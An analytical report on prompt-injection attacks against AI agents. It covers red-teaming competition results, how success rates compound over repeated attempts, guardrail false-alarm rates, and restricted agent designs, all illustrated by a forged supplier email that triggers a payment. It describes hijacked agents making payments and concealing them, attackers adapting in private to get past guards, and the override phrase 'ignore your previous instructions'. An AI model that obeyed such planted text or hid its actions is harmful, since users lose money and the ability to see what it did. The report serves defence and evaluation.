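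Attackers succeeded against all 13 models, but at very different rates. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded least often, in 0.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts. The rates for two smaller Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were 1.0 and 1.3 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 models also had low rates. The rate for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 4.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5 per cent of about 19,600 attempts. The remaining models came from xAI, Amazon, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. Attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of the 37 scenarios, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

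A buyer can't assume that a more capable model will resist attacks better. Across the 13 models, those with higher scores on a hard science test tended to have slightly lower attack success rates (a correlation of −0.31), but with so few models, this could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on the test, yet one had nearly twice the attack success rate of the other. The developer's training methods seem to matter more. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the American institute CAISI, therefore argues that comparisons of this kind can help users choose a model.

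After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on the original models and two others. Of these, 53 per cent worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 per cent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks transferred mostly from more resistant models to less resistant ones, so an attacker who beats the strongest model can often reuse the same attack on the others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, but none of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

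Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their attackers could see the whole conversation before writing and knew exactly which action to provoke, whereas a real attacker would have to guess or find out. Each attack had only one turn to work, so the competition didn't measure attacks that build up gradually. The organisers scored each attack once, although the same attack doesn't always work twice. Entrants chose their own targets, so models and scenarios received unequal attention. The researchers therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use.

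### How the rules shaped the results

The injection competition's total prize fund was about what the manufacturer's agent lost in one wrong payment, so a criminal who could steal that much from a single company would have good reason to work harder than a contestant. But few companies will ever face 464 people attacking at once with immediate feedback.

The top 50 entrants accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity. One of them wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not entered, the competition might have missed its most widely useful attack, and several models would have looked somewhat safer. The results therefore depend on which few dozen people took part, as well as on how well the models resist attacks.

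Prizes also direct people's effort. The 2025 challenge paid for the number of successful attacks, for speed, and for being first to break a model in a given scenario, so entrants had reason to try many targets instead of perfecting one attack. Gray Swan also set aside $10,000 to reward people who found harmless requests that the agents refused. This was sensible because an agent that refused every request would be useless, even though its attack success rate would be zero.

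In the injection competition, attackers succeeded in 4.8 per cent of attempts on agents with specialised tools, 3.1 per cent on agents operating a computer, and 2.5 per cent on coding agents. A larger share of coding scenarios would therefore have lowered the overall rate for the same models. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from records of real work, while language models simulated some of the tool results in other scenarios. They suspect that the models resisted better in coding because those scenarios looked more like the models' safety training. If so, the manufacturer should be wary of applying a coding result to an agent that handles invoices.

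The organisers also switched off reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before it answers, on most models that had it. This was meant to be fair to models without it, but many customers leave reasoning on. Reasoning seems to help a little, though not always. Replayed attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30 per cent of the time with reasoning and 35 per cent without. In the 2025 challenge, reasoning lowered the attack success rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 1.61 to 1.47 per cent, but o3-mini did slightly worse at its higher reasoning setting. Switching off reasoning cannot explain the ranking, because Gemini 2.5 Pro finished last with its reasoning on.

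Most scenarios in the injection competition had two automated judges. A program checked whether the harmful action had happened, and a language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, with a pass mark of 7. The organisers based the pass mark on experience in earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data. A stricter or laxer mark would have changed every rate.

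Requiring concealment had a larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the second judge. Only about 24 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed it, so its 0.5 per cent rate implies harmful actions in about 2 per cent of attempts. That figure is approximate because nine scenarios used only one judge. Counting harmful actions alone reduces the gap between the two models from about seventeenfold to about eightfold. The manufacturer would care about both counts, because a payment has still left the account even if the agent reports it openly.

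Human review corrects only some of the judges' mistakes. In the 2025 challenge, entrants had reason to appeal when a judge wrongly rejected an attack, but not when it wrongly accepted one. Automated checks can also miss a harmful act that takes an unexpected form, such as a payment split in two when the program checks for a single payment.

The injection competition's organisers asked developers to switch off any filters around their models, so a product that includes filters may do better than its model did in the competition.

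### Newer models and later rounds

Developers have since published lower figures for some models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. They give the chance that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds at least once:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
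| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Claude Opus 5. This comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic published it and its own models did best. But Claude models also had the lowest rates of successful attacks in both of Gray Swan's competitions, where entrants didn't know which model they were attacking. OpenAI's results barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that resistance doesn't improve automatically with each release. Schneier, a security specialist, thinks that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

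Reflection, an American developer, released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several tests of the model's resistance to hostile instructions. In the simplest, Reflection planted the same fixed message for every model in the material that the agent read. Beam carried out the planted instruction in 3.1 per cent of 949 runs on one set of tasks and 3.6 per cent of 560 runs on another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did so, while Inkling 1T did so in 43.4 and 45.4 per cent of runs. When Reflection added a short standing instruction to treat tool results as data and not as commands, Beam's rates fell to 0.3 per cent and zero.

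Reflection also measured how often the agents finished their assigned tasks, since an agent can have a low attack success rate simply because it does little. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had an attack success rate of 1.2 per cent on the larger set, but completed only about 61 per cent of its tasks there even without an attack.

Reflection then hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. For prompt injection, Gray Swan collected 85 records of agents at work and gave Shade up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Reflection reports the share of attempts that worked and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. Across the group of tests that included prompt injection, single attempts seldom succeeded, but repeated attempts could succeed in most scenarios. Reflection advises caution in comparing Beam with other models on the prompt injection test, because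 Gray Swan had trained the injection attacker on Claude models and because replaying a recorded task on a different model can produce odd behaviour.

Gray Swan had planned to repeat the injection competition every quarter, and according to Reflection it held rounds in late 2025, in early 2026, and then in April, June, July and August. New rounds keep the attacks up to date, but they make progress harder to measure because the scenarios, models and attackers all change at once. Replaying old attacks on new models avoids that problem, but developers can train against those attacks because Gray Swan gives them the ones used on their own models.

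Beam is also a target in a three-week public bug bounty, a contest that pays people for reporting weaknesses, which Reflection is sponsoring with other developers. The targets are models inside the software that customers use, so they are closer to deployed agents than the competition's scenarios were. Bigger prizes may also attract better attackers. In October 2026 Gray Swan announced in its *Latest News* a challenge worth $300,000, seven and a half times the fund of the 2025 injection competition.

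### From one attempt to many

A small chance of success per attempt adds up. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker has about an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and an 87 per cent chance in 100. Even at 0.5 per cent, the best rate in the injection competition, someone who sent the purchasing agent ten hostile emails a day would have about a two-thirds chance of getting through within 22 working days. Many of the thousands of other emails the agent receives would be harmless and so wouldn't count as attempts.

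Real attempts aren't independent, however, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. For Gray Swan's automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the formula would turn the 4.7 per cent success rate for one attempt into 38 per cent for ten and over 99 per cent for a hundred. The actual rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also reports. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula would also give too high a rate, turning 3.1 per cent for one attempt into 38 per cent for 15, when the reported figure is 20.0 per cent.

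The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose each attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 has a 7.5 per cent chance of succeeding in 63 per cent of scenarios, and no chance in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is then 4.7 per cent, as reported. It rises to 34 per cent after ten attempts and 63 per cent after a hundred, almost exactly matching the published results. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't prove that over a third of the scenarios were safe. But an average over scenarios can mislead a company whose agent works in conditions like those of the vulnerable scenarios.

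An attacker who sees the agent's replies can drop what failed and build on what nearly worked, so his fiftieth attempt has a better chance than his first. He can also reuse any attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who has one of these attacks therefore has a chance of around 50 per cent or more per attempt, even on a model whose published attack success rate is 0.5 per cent.

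An attacker may not need to practise on the manufacturer he is targeting. He can practise on his own account with the same model, or on another model, and send the manufacturer only the finished email. The manufacturer would then see one hostile message in its logs, and a limit on repeated attempts would not have stopped him. The "upper bound" of Dziemian and colleagues therefore needs careful reading. Their entrants knew more than most real attackers, which raises the success rate, but the rate also counts failed attempts that a well-prepared attacker would make in private, which lowers it.

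### When no attack succeeds

An agent that passes every test can still have a failure rate above zero. If the true failure rate is p, the agent passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the failure rate. After 300 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

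DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never carried out Reflection's planted instruction in 949 runs, so the upper bound on how often it would do so is about 0.3 per cent. Small tests support much weaker conclusions. In another part of the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam did not follow an instruction hidden in documentation in any of five runs. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few runs, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 45 per cent, so Beam might still follow the instruction almost half the time.

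Even 949 runs are weaker evidence for a buyer than the number suggests. Reflection produced them by combining attack goals with 97 ordinary tasks, so many runs shared a task and weren't independent. If only the 97 tasks counted as separate tests, the bound would rise to about 3 per cent. All the runs also used the same attack message. The calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, but an attacker who learns that one message fails will write a different one. Reflection says that its result covers one fixed attack and not attackers who adapt. Dziemian and colleagues point to other defences whose makers had reported attack success rates of zero, but which attackers easily got past once they tailored their methods.

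Testers can reduce this problem by letting people or programs adapt their attacks to the agent, as competitions and Shade do. If such a search finds no successful attack, that is better evidence of resistance than thousands of repetitions of one message. But its attempts are not independent either, so testers can report only how much effort these attackers spent without success. They can't use that to calculate the agent's failure rate against the next attacker.

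### Which figures can be compared

Published figures for a single model differ enormously. All of these describe Claude Opus 4.5:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Competition attempts that did harm and passed the concealment test | Dziemian and colleagues |
| About 2% | Competition attempts that did harm, hidden or not | Calculated from the same paper |
| 2.5% | Replayed attacks that had beaten at least one of the 13 models | Dziemian and colleagues |
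| 4.7% | Single attempts in Gray Swan's benchmark | The Decoder |
| 35% | Competition scenarios broken at least once | Dziemian and colleagues |
| 50% or more | Replayed attacks that had already beaten this model | Dziemian and colleagues |
| 63% | Success within 100 attempts in Gray Swan's benchmark | The Decoder |

A seller could accurately quote the first figure, and a rival the last. Comparisons are safest between models that faced the same attackers, scenarios, settings and number of attempts in the same test. The Claude Opus 5 table meets most of these conditions. So does Reflection's test, but it uses a fixed message and so provides little evidence about attackers who adapt. Within one competition, large differences such as 0.5 against 8.5 per cent are believable because most models faced a similar number of entrants, but small differences are not. Models that joined late or skipped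 some scenarios need separate treatment. DeepSeek V3.1, for instance, couldn't process images, so it faced 29 scenarios instead of 37.

The two competitions' results aren't comparable, because the 2025 challenge included direct attacks and didn't require concealment, and the models were different. The lowest attack success rate fell from 1.47 to 0.5 per cent, while the highest rose from 6.49 to 8.5 per cent. A better sign of progress is that the same replayed attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Pro.

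An attack's success rate depends partly on how many attempts the attacker gets. Claude Opus 5's rate of 2.0 per cent is higher than the 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, but it covers 15 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the rate per attempt would be about 0.13 per cent. Even with this conversion, the results can't establish how much Anthropic improved its model, because the two tests used different scenarios and scoring.

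## How much protection do commercial safeguards give a deployed agent?

The competitions on Arena mostly tested models without the filters that a customer can add. Suppose the manufacturer has added several safeguards to its purchasing agent, and the agent receives the forged supplier email, which gives new bank details and asks for an overdue invoice of 40,000 euros to be paid today. The agent follows the email and issues a tool call to pay the money into the new account. Whether the payment goes through depends on which safeguards the manufacturer bought.

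### One payment and four safeguards

A text classifier can act earliest, because it inspects an email before the agent reads it. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such controls check, gives several examples, including Llama Guard and LlamaFirewall. Llama Guard is a model that only screens text. LlamaFirewall detects attempts to get around a model's rules, scans the code an agent writes, and checks that the agent's actions fit the user's goal.

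Classifiers do well when an attack uses telltale wording such as "ignore your previous instructions". The forged email contains nothing like that. Real suppliers also write to say they have changed banks, so a classifier that blocked every such notice would block genuine ones. The crudest tools look only for known patterns. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which presents a detector called prompt-shield, reports results on three outside collections of attacks. On subtle indirect injections, pattern matching reached a ceiling of 35 to 45 per cent.

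A rule about permitted actions applies to the payment, whatever the email says. The payment system might enforce the 5,000-euro limit on unsupervised payments, or refuse any account that isn't on an approved list. Either rule stops this payment. But the attacker could get around the limit by sending eight invoices for 4,900 euros each, and around the list if the agent is allowed to edit it.

A check on identity and task compares a tool call with what the agent is supposed to be doing. Kontext sells software that does this. According to Tech.eu, the software sits between agents and their tools and considers the agent's identity, the action it requests, the target of the action and its assigned task. If a manufacturer has assigned an agent only to match invoices against orders, a payment falls outside the task and Kontext should block it. If the task includes paying suppliers, a payment to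 the wrong account number still looks correct, because the agent, the tool and the task are all as expected.

A monitor that reviews the sequence of actions has more information than one that checks each action separately. Reading an email, changing a supplier's bank details and paying an invoice are each normal, but doing all three within two minutes for an account that has never appeared before is suspicious. Pretxt sells a product that compares an agent's behaviour with the customer's own procedures and steers the agent back when it departs from them. It could hold the payment until somebody had telephoned the supplier, if the manufacturer's procedures included that step. A monitor that reviews only finished runs would detect the fraud after the payment had been made.

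The table extends the same reasoning to the other causes of a wrong payment, showing what each safeguard could catch if it worked perfectly.

| Cause | Text classifier | Rule on actions | Identity and task check | Sequence monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged email | If the wording resembles an attack | If the account is new or the sum too large | If paying is outside the task | Probably, from the sudden change of account |
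| Invoice sent twice | No | If the sum is too large | No | If it compares earlier payments |
| Employee paying his own firm in instalments | No | If new payees need approval | Not if he may assign the task | Possibly, from sums just under the limit |
| Paying early to speed up deliveries | No | If the rule covers due dates | If early payment is outside the task | Possibly, over many payments |

Real products mix these methods. Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* describes small language models, which Capsule calls "Guardian Agents", that evaluate each action in context and can block it. Capsule also offers ClawGuard, free software that adds a checkpoint before every tool call. Checkpoints can also give the agent feedback. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) examine a call before it runs and return a verdict and a list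 of the problems they found, which the agent can then try to correct.

### What the vendors have measured

Kontext and Capsule make no measurable claim in either article, and give no detection rate or false alarm rate. Kontext offers an observe mode, which shows a customer what its policies would have blocked without interrupting work. After a month in this mode, the manufacturer would know how many legitimate payments the product would have stopped, but would know much less about the attacks it had missed.

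Pretxt says its product reduced the share of agent actions that broke company policy from nearly one in five to zero on AutomationBench, a test published by the automation company Zapier. It also says the product is 60 times faster because it doesn't use a language model as a judge. Pretxt's founders think such judges add delay, cost and guesswork (Wheatley, 2026, *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer*).

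AutomationBench seems a reasonable choice of test, but it measures whether agents do ordinary work properly, so a good result is little evidence of how they handle forged emails. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the benchmark sets tasks across several business applications, such as finance and support, and scores them by checking the final state of simulated systems. Some checks penalise unwanted actions, such as emailing the whole company to be sure of reaching one person.

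Pretxt's announcement also omits the number of runs, without which nobody can tell how high the true failure rate might still be, and the number of tasks the agents finished with the product switched on. A buyer would need both figures.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the purchasing agent makes 100,000 tool calls a month and 100 of them are hostile. If a classifier catches 95 per cent of the hostile calls and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it will raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones (1 per cent of 99,900), so under 9 per cent of its alarms will be real.

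In general, if a share π of calls is hostile, the classifier detects a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

| Hostile calls in 100,000 | Detected | Wrongly flagged | Alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 1,094 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 1% | 1,099 | 9.1% |
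| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 195 | 48.7% |
| 10 | 95% | 1% | 1,009 | 0.9% |
| 50,000 | 95% | 1% | 48,000 | 99.0% |

Perfect detection barely increases the share of alarms that are real, but cutting false alarms by 90 per cent increases it more than fivefold. The last row resembles many published tests, in which half the examples are attacks. A vendor could truthfully report that 99 per cent of its alarms were real in such a test, even though the same product would give the manufacturer about ten false alarms for every real one.

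If a clerk needs five minutes to check an alarm, 1,094 alarms take 91 hours, more than half of a full-time job. The clerk is also likely to become less attentive after hundreds of false alarms. Excessive false alarms are an old problem in computer security. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation in which only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

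The manufacturer could save the clerk's time by letting the classifier block every call it flags, but then 999 legitimate calls would fail. If processing an invoice takes ten calls and a single flag stops the agent, up to 10 per cent of invoices would stall. The real share would be somewhat lower, because false alarms tend to cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector of calls that leak information, set to flag a nominal 5 per cent of calls. If the flags had been independent, about 69 per cent of runs would have had at least one, but only 59 per cent did. Because that share is still high, the paper recommends a stricter threshold for halting an agent than for sending one call to a reviewer. Five hostile calls get past the classifier whether the manufacturer blocks flagged calls or has the clerk review them.

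False alarms may also be more common for a purchasing agent than for most agents, because paying suppliers is a legitimate use of a very sensitive tool. *StepGuard* (2026) examined the 307 harmless cases that its own guard had wrongly flagged and found that 43.6 per cent were legitimate uses of sensitive tools. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that many guard models flag harmless calls once a hostile instruction appears anywhere in the agent's history. One forged email could therefore delay payment of the genuine invoices that arrive after it, even if the agent had ignored the email.

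In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured this effect on monitors that score the record of a finished session. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They then tested several detectors. One gave a hijacked session a higher score than a harmless one about 88 per cent of the time. If 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked, it would still raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and if one session in 1,000 were hijacked, it would raise about 250.

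Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, the part of LlamaFirewall that checks whether an agent's latest action fits the user's request. It ranked sessions better, but if 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked, fewer than 10 per cent of its alerts would be real. The test only approximates the product, because they ran AlignmentCheck after the sessions had ended, without LlamaFirewall's other layers, and on a different language model from Meta's default.

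### How guardrails do in comparative tests

Few comparisons of guardrails are fully independent, because researchers who build a test often enter a detector of their own. The largest recent comparison, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes from Perplexity, which makes a browser agent, and two universities. It combines hostile instructions that the agent encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026 with older examples to make 38,675 pairs of pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains the attack, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the topic or layout of hostile pages.

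They tested 16 general models and Perplexity's detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 9,175 of the pairs. The table gives results for pages in HTML, the code behind a web page. The detection rates are calculated from the accuracy and false-alarm rates that Chen and colleagues report, and the values in the last column are calculated with the formula above.

| Detector | Attacks detected | Clean pages flagged | Share of alarms real if 1 page in 1,000 is hostile |
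|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | 0.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks as good as Perplexity's detector on detection rate alone, but Haiku flagged two-thirds of the clean pages. Perplexity's small specialised detector also costs less to run, at about 18 cents per 1,000 pages compared with $19 or more for the frontier models. However, it had an advantage because it was trained on other pairs from the same collection. When given the same pages as simplified text, it flagged 7.4 per cent of the clean ones.

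The test probably overstates how well every detector works. Perplexity's classifier or a list of typical phrases first flagged most of the attacks in the collection, and a majority vote of three frontier models then confirmed them. This process would rarely have picked up an attack as inconspicuous as the forged supplier email.

Chen and colleagues also gave 15 of the models an ordinary task on the hostile pages. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model had recognised the attack when asked only to look for one. This is a good argument for a separate check, even one that uses the same model as the agent. It also means a buyer can learn little about how a model will behave at work from its skill at spotting attacks.

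Scanners can perform much worse on harder test examples. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested LLM Guard, a scanner for hostile prompts, on examples that included harmless text with suspicious-looking language. With its threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless text, LLM Guard caught none of the attacks. At 5 per cent, it caught 0.3 per cent of them. The base-rate example's assumption of 95 per cent detection at 1 per cent false alarms is therefore generous for some products.

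A good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one benchmark did no better than chance on a second, although one of the designs was almost perfect on the second when trained on it. The manufacturer should therefore ask for a trial on its own agent's records, with its own tools.

Besides raising alarms, guardrails can stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports 300 runs of a coding agent with the paper's own guardrails. In 55 of them, an intervention kept the agent from completing some legitimate work. The main remaining problem, according to the paper, is that agents give up after a block when they could safely continue with something else. Pretxt makes the same complaint about its rivals, so its idea of steering the agent at least targets a real weakness.

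*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) provides similar evidence from robots. An unguarded robot agent completed 61.9 per cent of its safe tasks. It completed 59.2 per cent when Llama Guard checked what it perceived, with a false alarm rate of 2.7 per cent, and 45.2 per cent when another guardrail checked its plans, with a false alarm rate of 26.8 per cent. The slowest guardrail made the agent take about 20 times as long. That delay matters less for processing invoices than for controlling a robot, but it would add to the computing bill.

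### Limiting what the agent can do

Another approach is to assume that some hostile text will get through and to limit the harm it can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states that once an agent has read untrusted material, it must be impossible for that material to trigger a harmful action. The paper argues that even better detectors will still rely on rules of thumb, which makes them brittle.

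One design, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything from outside. For the purchasing agent, the program might be to read each invoice, match it against an order, and pay the matches into the account on file. Whatever text the forged email contains, it can't add a step that changes the bank details. CaMeL also controls where information may flow. If the program took an account number from the email, the system could treat the number as untrusted and refuse to pay into that account. *SPA* (2026) extends this idea to agents that remember earlier requests, since a hostile instruction could otherwise sit in a saved file and take effect during a later task.

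Other designs are less rigid. Tool Filter selects the tools the task needs at the start and removes the rest. Progent adjusts the agent's access to tools during the task. DRIFT makes a plan first, but a second component can approve departures from it.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, compared designs like these with text classifiers on 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and everyday errands. They combined the tasks with planted instructions to make 560 attack cases. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent:

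| Safeguard | Kind | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI | Text classifier | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | Text classifier | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Text classifier | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Tool Filter | Restricted design | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Restricted design | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
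| DRIFT | Restricted design | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Restricted design | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With ProtectAI, the agent completed no tasks even when nobody attacked, so the low attack success rate has no practical value. PromptGuard 2 let the agent work normally when there was no attack. When it detected hostile text, it discarded the whole document, including the parts the agent needed, and it still missed most of the attacks that mattered. DRIFT offered the best compromise among the classifiers and restricted designs, but it reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

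The defenses would probably interfere less with the manufacturer's agent than they did with the agents in this test. Li and colleagues built every task so that the agent had to change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in first. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark where only 6 of 97 tasks need a change of plan, CaMeL blocks nearly all attacks and the agent still completes much of its work. Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, whereas a company could let a person handle whatever the fixed plan doesn't cover. Some of the same researchers created PIGuard and DRIFT, which is a reason to be cautious about DRIFT's good results but hardly about PIGuard's poor ones.

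How much usefulness a restricted design gives up therefore depends on how predictable the work is. Paying an invoice that matches an order follows the same steps every time, so the manufacturer would lose little by fixing them in advance, but the steps in negotiating with a supplier over a damaged delivery vary. The manufacturer would get a better estimate than either benchmark offers by counting how many of last month's tasks would have fitted a fixed plan.

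Restricting what an agent can do also leaves gaps. A fixed program will process a duplicate invoice if it doesn't check for duplicates. Because the program is made from the user's request, it doesn't protect against a dishonest employee who writes that request. And an agent that can't misuse its tools can still give its user a false summary of what it read.

In the same comparison, training the model itself to ignore planted instructions reduced task completion less. Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained this way, completed 53.4 per cent of tasks under attack, though 9.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues think this approach may be more practical, but their attacks all used the same well-known wording, which they admit is weak against the newest models.

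### Do imperfect layers still raise the attacker's costs?

Studies have generally found that safeguards that stop most fixed attacks stop far fewer when attackers can revise their attempts. Defenders of commercial guardrails can reply that an imperfect safeguard is still useful if it makes attacks slower and riskier, and that several imperfect layers should therefore be better than one.

Chen and colleagues provide a way to test the first part of this reply. They attacked the same agent, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without BrowseSafe-Guard, on 1,024 tasks with up to 64 attempts at each:

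| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the original attack | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Same, where the attacker wanted an action such as a changed record | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Average attempts, counting failures as 64 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The guard blocked 94.5 per cent of the original hostile pages, almost the same rate as the classifier in the base-rate example, but a patient attacker still succeeded in most tasks. Getting past the guard took only about seven more attempts, a small obstacle for a program that can run all night. The guard was much more useful against attackers who plant one text and don't try again, preventing about two-thirds of their successes.

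Seven extra attempts hardly hinder an attacker who can buy the same guard and practise on it in private. If he has to practise on the manufacturer's agent, each blocked attempt leaves a record, and anyone who notices a dozen from one sender can block him. Most of this advantage is lost if nobody reads the guard's alarms, which is more likely when a thousand a month are false.

Adding safeguards helps less than it would if they failed independently. Two independent safeguards that each missed 5 per cent of attacks would together miss only 0.25 per cent, but in practice an attack that gets past one often gets past the other. Chen and colleagues had the model GPT-OSS 20B check three versions of each page, and counted an attack as caught if any check flagged it. The three checks together caught 88 per cent of attacks, compared with 74 per cent for the best single check and about 97 per cent if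 the misses had been independent. False alarms also add up across checks. GPT-OSS flagged 35 per cent of clean pages in one version alone, so a system that blocked a page after any flag would block at least about that share of clean pages. A payment limit and a text classifier probably overlap less than three text checks do, because the limit doesn't depend on the wording of an email.

Even so, a mediocre guard can be worth having when a single loss is large. Suppose each harmless task the guard disrupts costs 20 euros of a clerk's time, and each successful attack costs 40,000 euros. In the test, the guard reduced completion of harmless tasks by 6.6 percentage points, which would cost the manufacturer about 1.33 euros per task. When an attacker had 64 attempts to make the agent take an action, the guard reduced his chance of success by 15.5 percentage points, which would save about 6,200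 euros per attacked task. The guard would therefore pay for itself if more than about one task in 4,700 were attacked. This is only a rough guide, because the test used web pages, not invoices.

If the payment system capped each unsupervised payment at 5,000 euros, and the agent could make only one payment per task, the most an attacker could gain from one attack would fall to an eighth. The guard would then pay for itself only if attackers targeted more than about one task in 580. A manufacturer that sets the limit first may need the guard much less.

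## What research do companies and universities each do?

Company and academic research on agents overlap a great deal, partly because the same people often do both. Perplexity tested its browser guard with two universities, and Gray Swan wrote the paper on its injection competition with AI developers and government institutes.

### From university papers to products

Gray Swan's founders, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, have spent over a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack, according to the company's funding announcement. In 2023 they and several colleagues showed that a computer search could find random-looking strings of characters that defeat a model's safety training. Gray Swan also lists papers by its researchers on representation engineering and circuit breakers. Representation engineering involves finding patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts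 such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening them to steer the model. Circuit breakers are a training method that disrupts the model's processing when its internal state starts to resemble one that leads to harmful output. Unlike a text filter, which has to recognise each new wording of an attack, a circuit breaker is meant to work regardless of the wording.

Gray Swan AI mainly added scale. According to its entry for a New York conference, its founders first did red teaming for frontier developers, which led them to build Arena. The platform has since produced more than a million records of attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train Shade and Cygnal. Few university groups could do this, since it takes prize money, permanent staff and customers who report failures.

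Gray Swan also turned circuit breakers into a service. It sells safety training to makers of open-weight models and promises that the safeguards will be harder to remove and will barely reduce the models' capability. It gives no figures for either promise on its sales page.

Carnegie Mellon's work is hard to separate from Gray Swan's. Kolter heads the university's machine learning department and advises Gray Swan. He also sits on OpenAI's board, which bears on Gray Swan's independence. Alexander Robey, a postdoctoral researcher whom Kolter supervises, is also affiliated with Gray Swan. Young researchers in this position can work on real customer problems. But readers shouldn't count a paper from the department and one from the company as independent support for a method.

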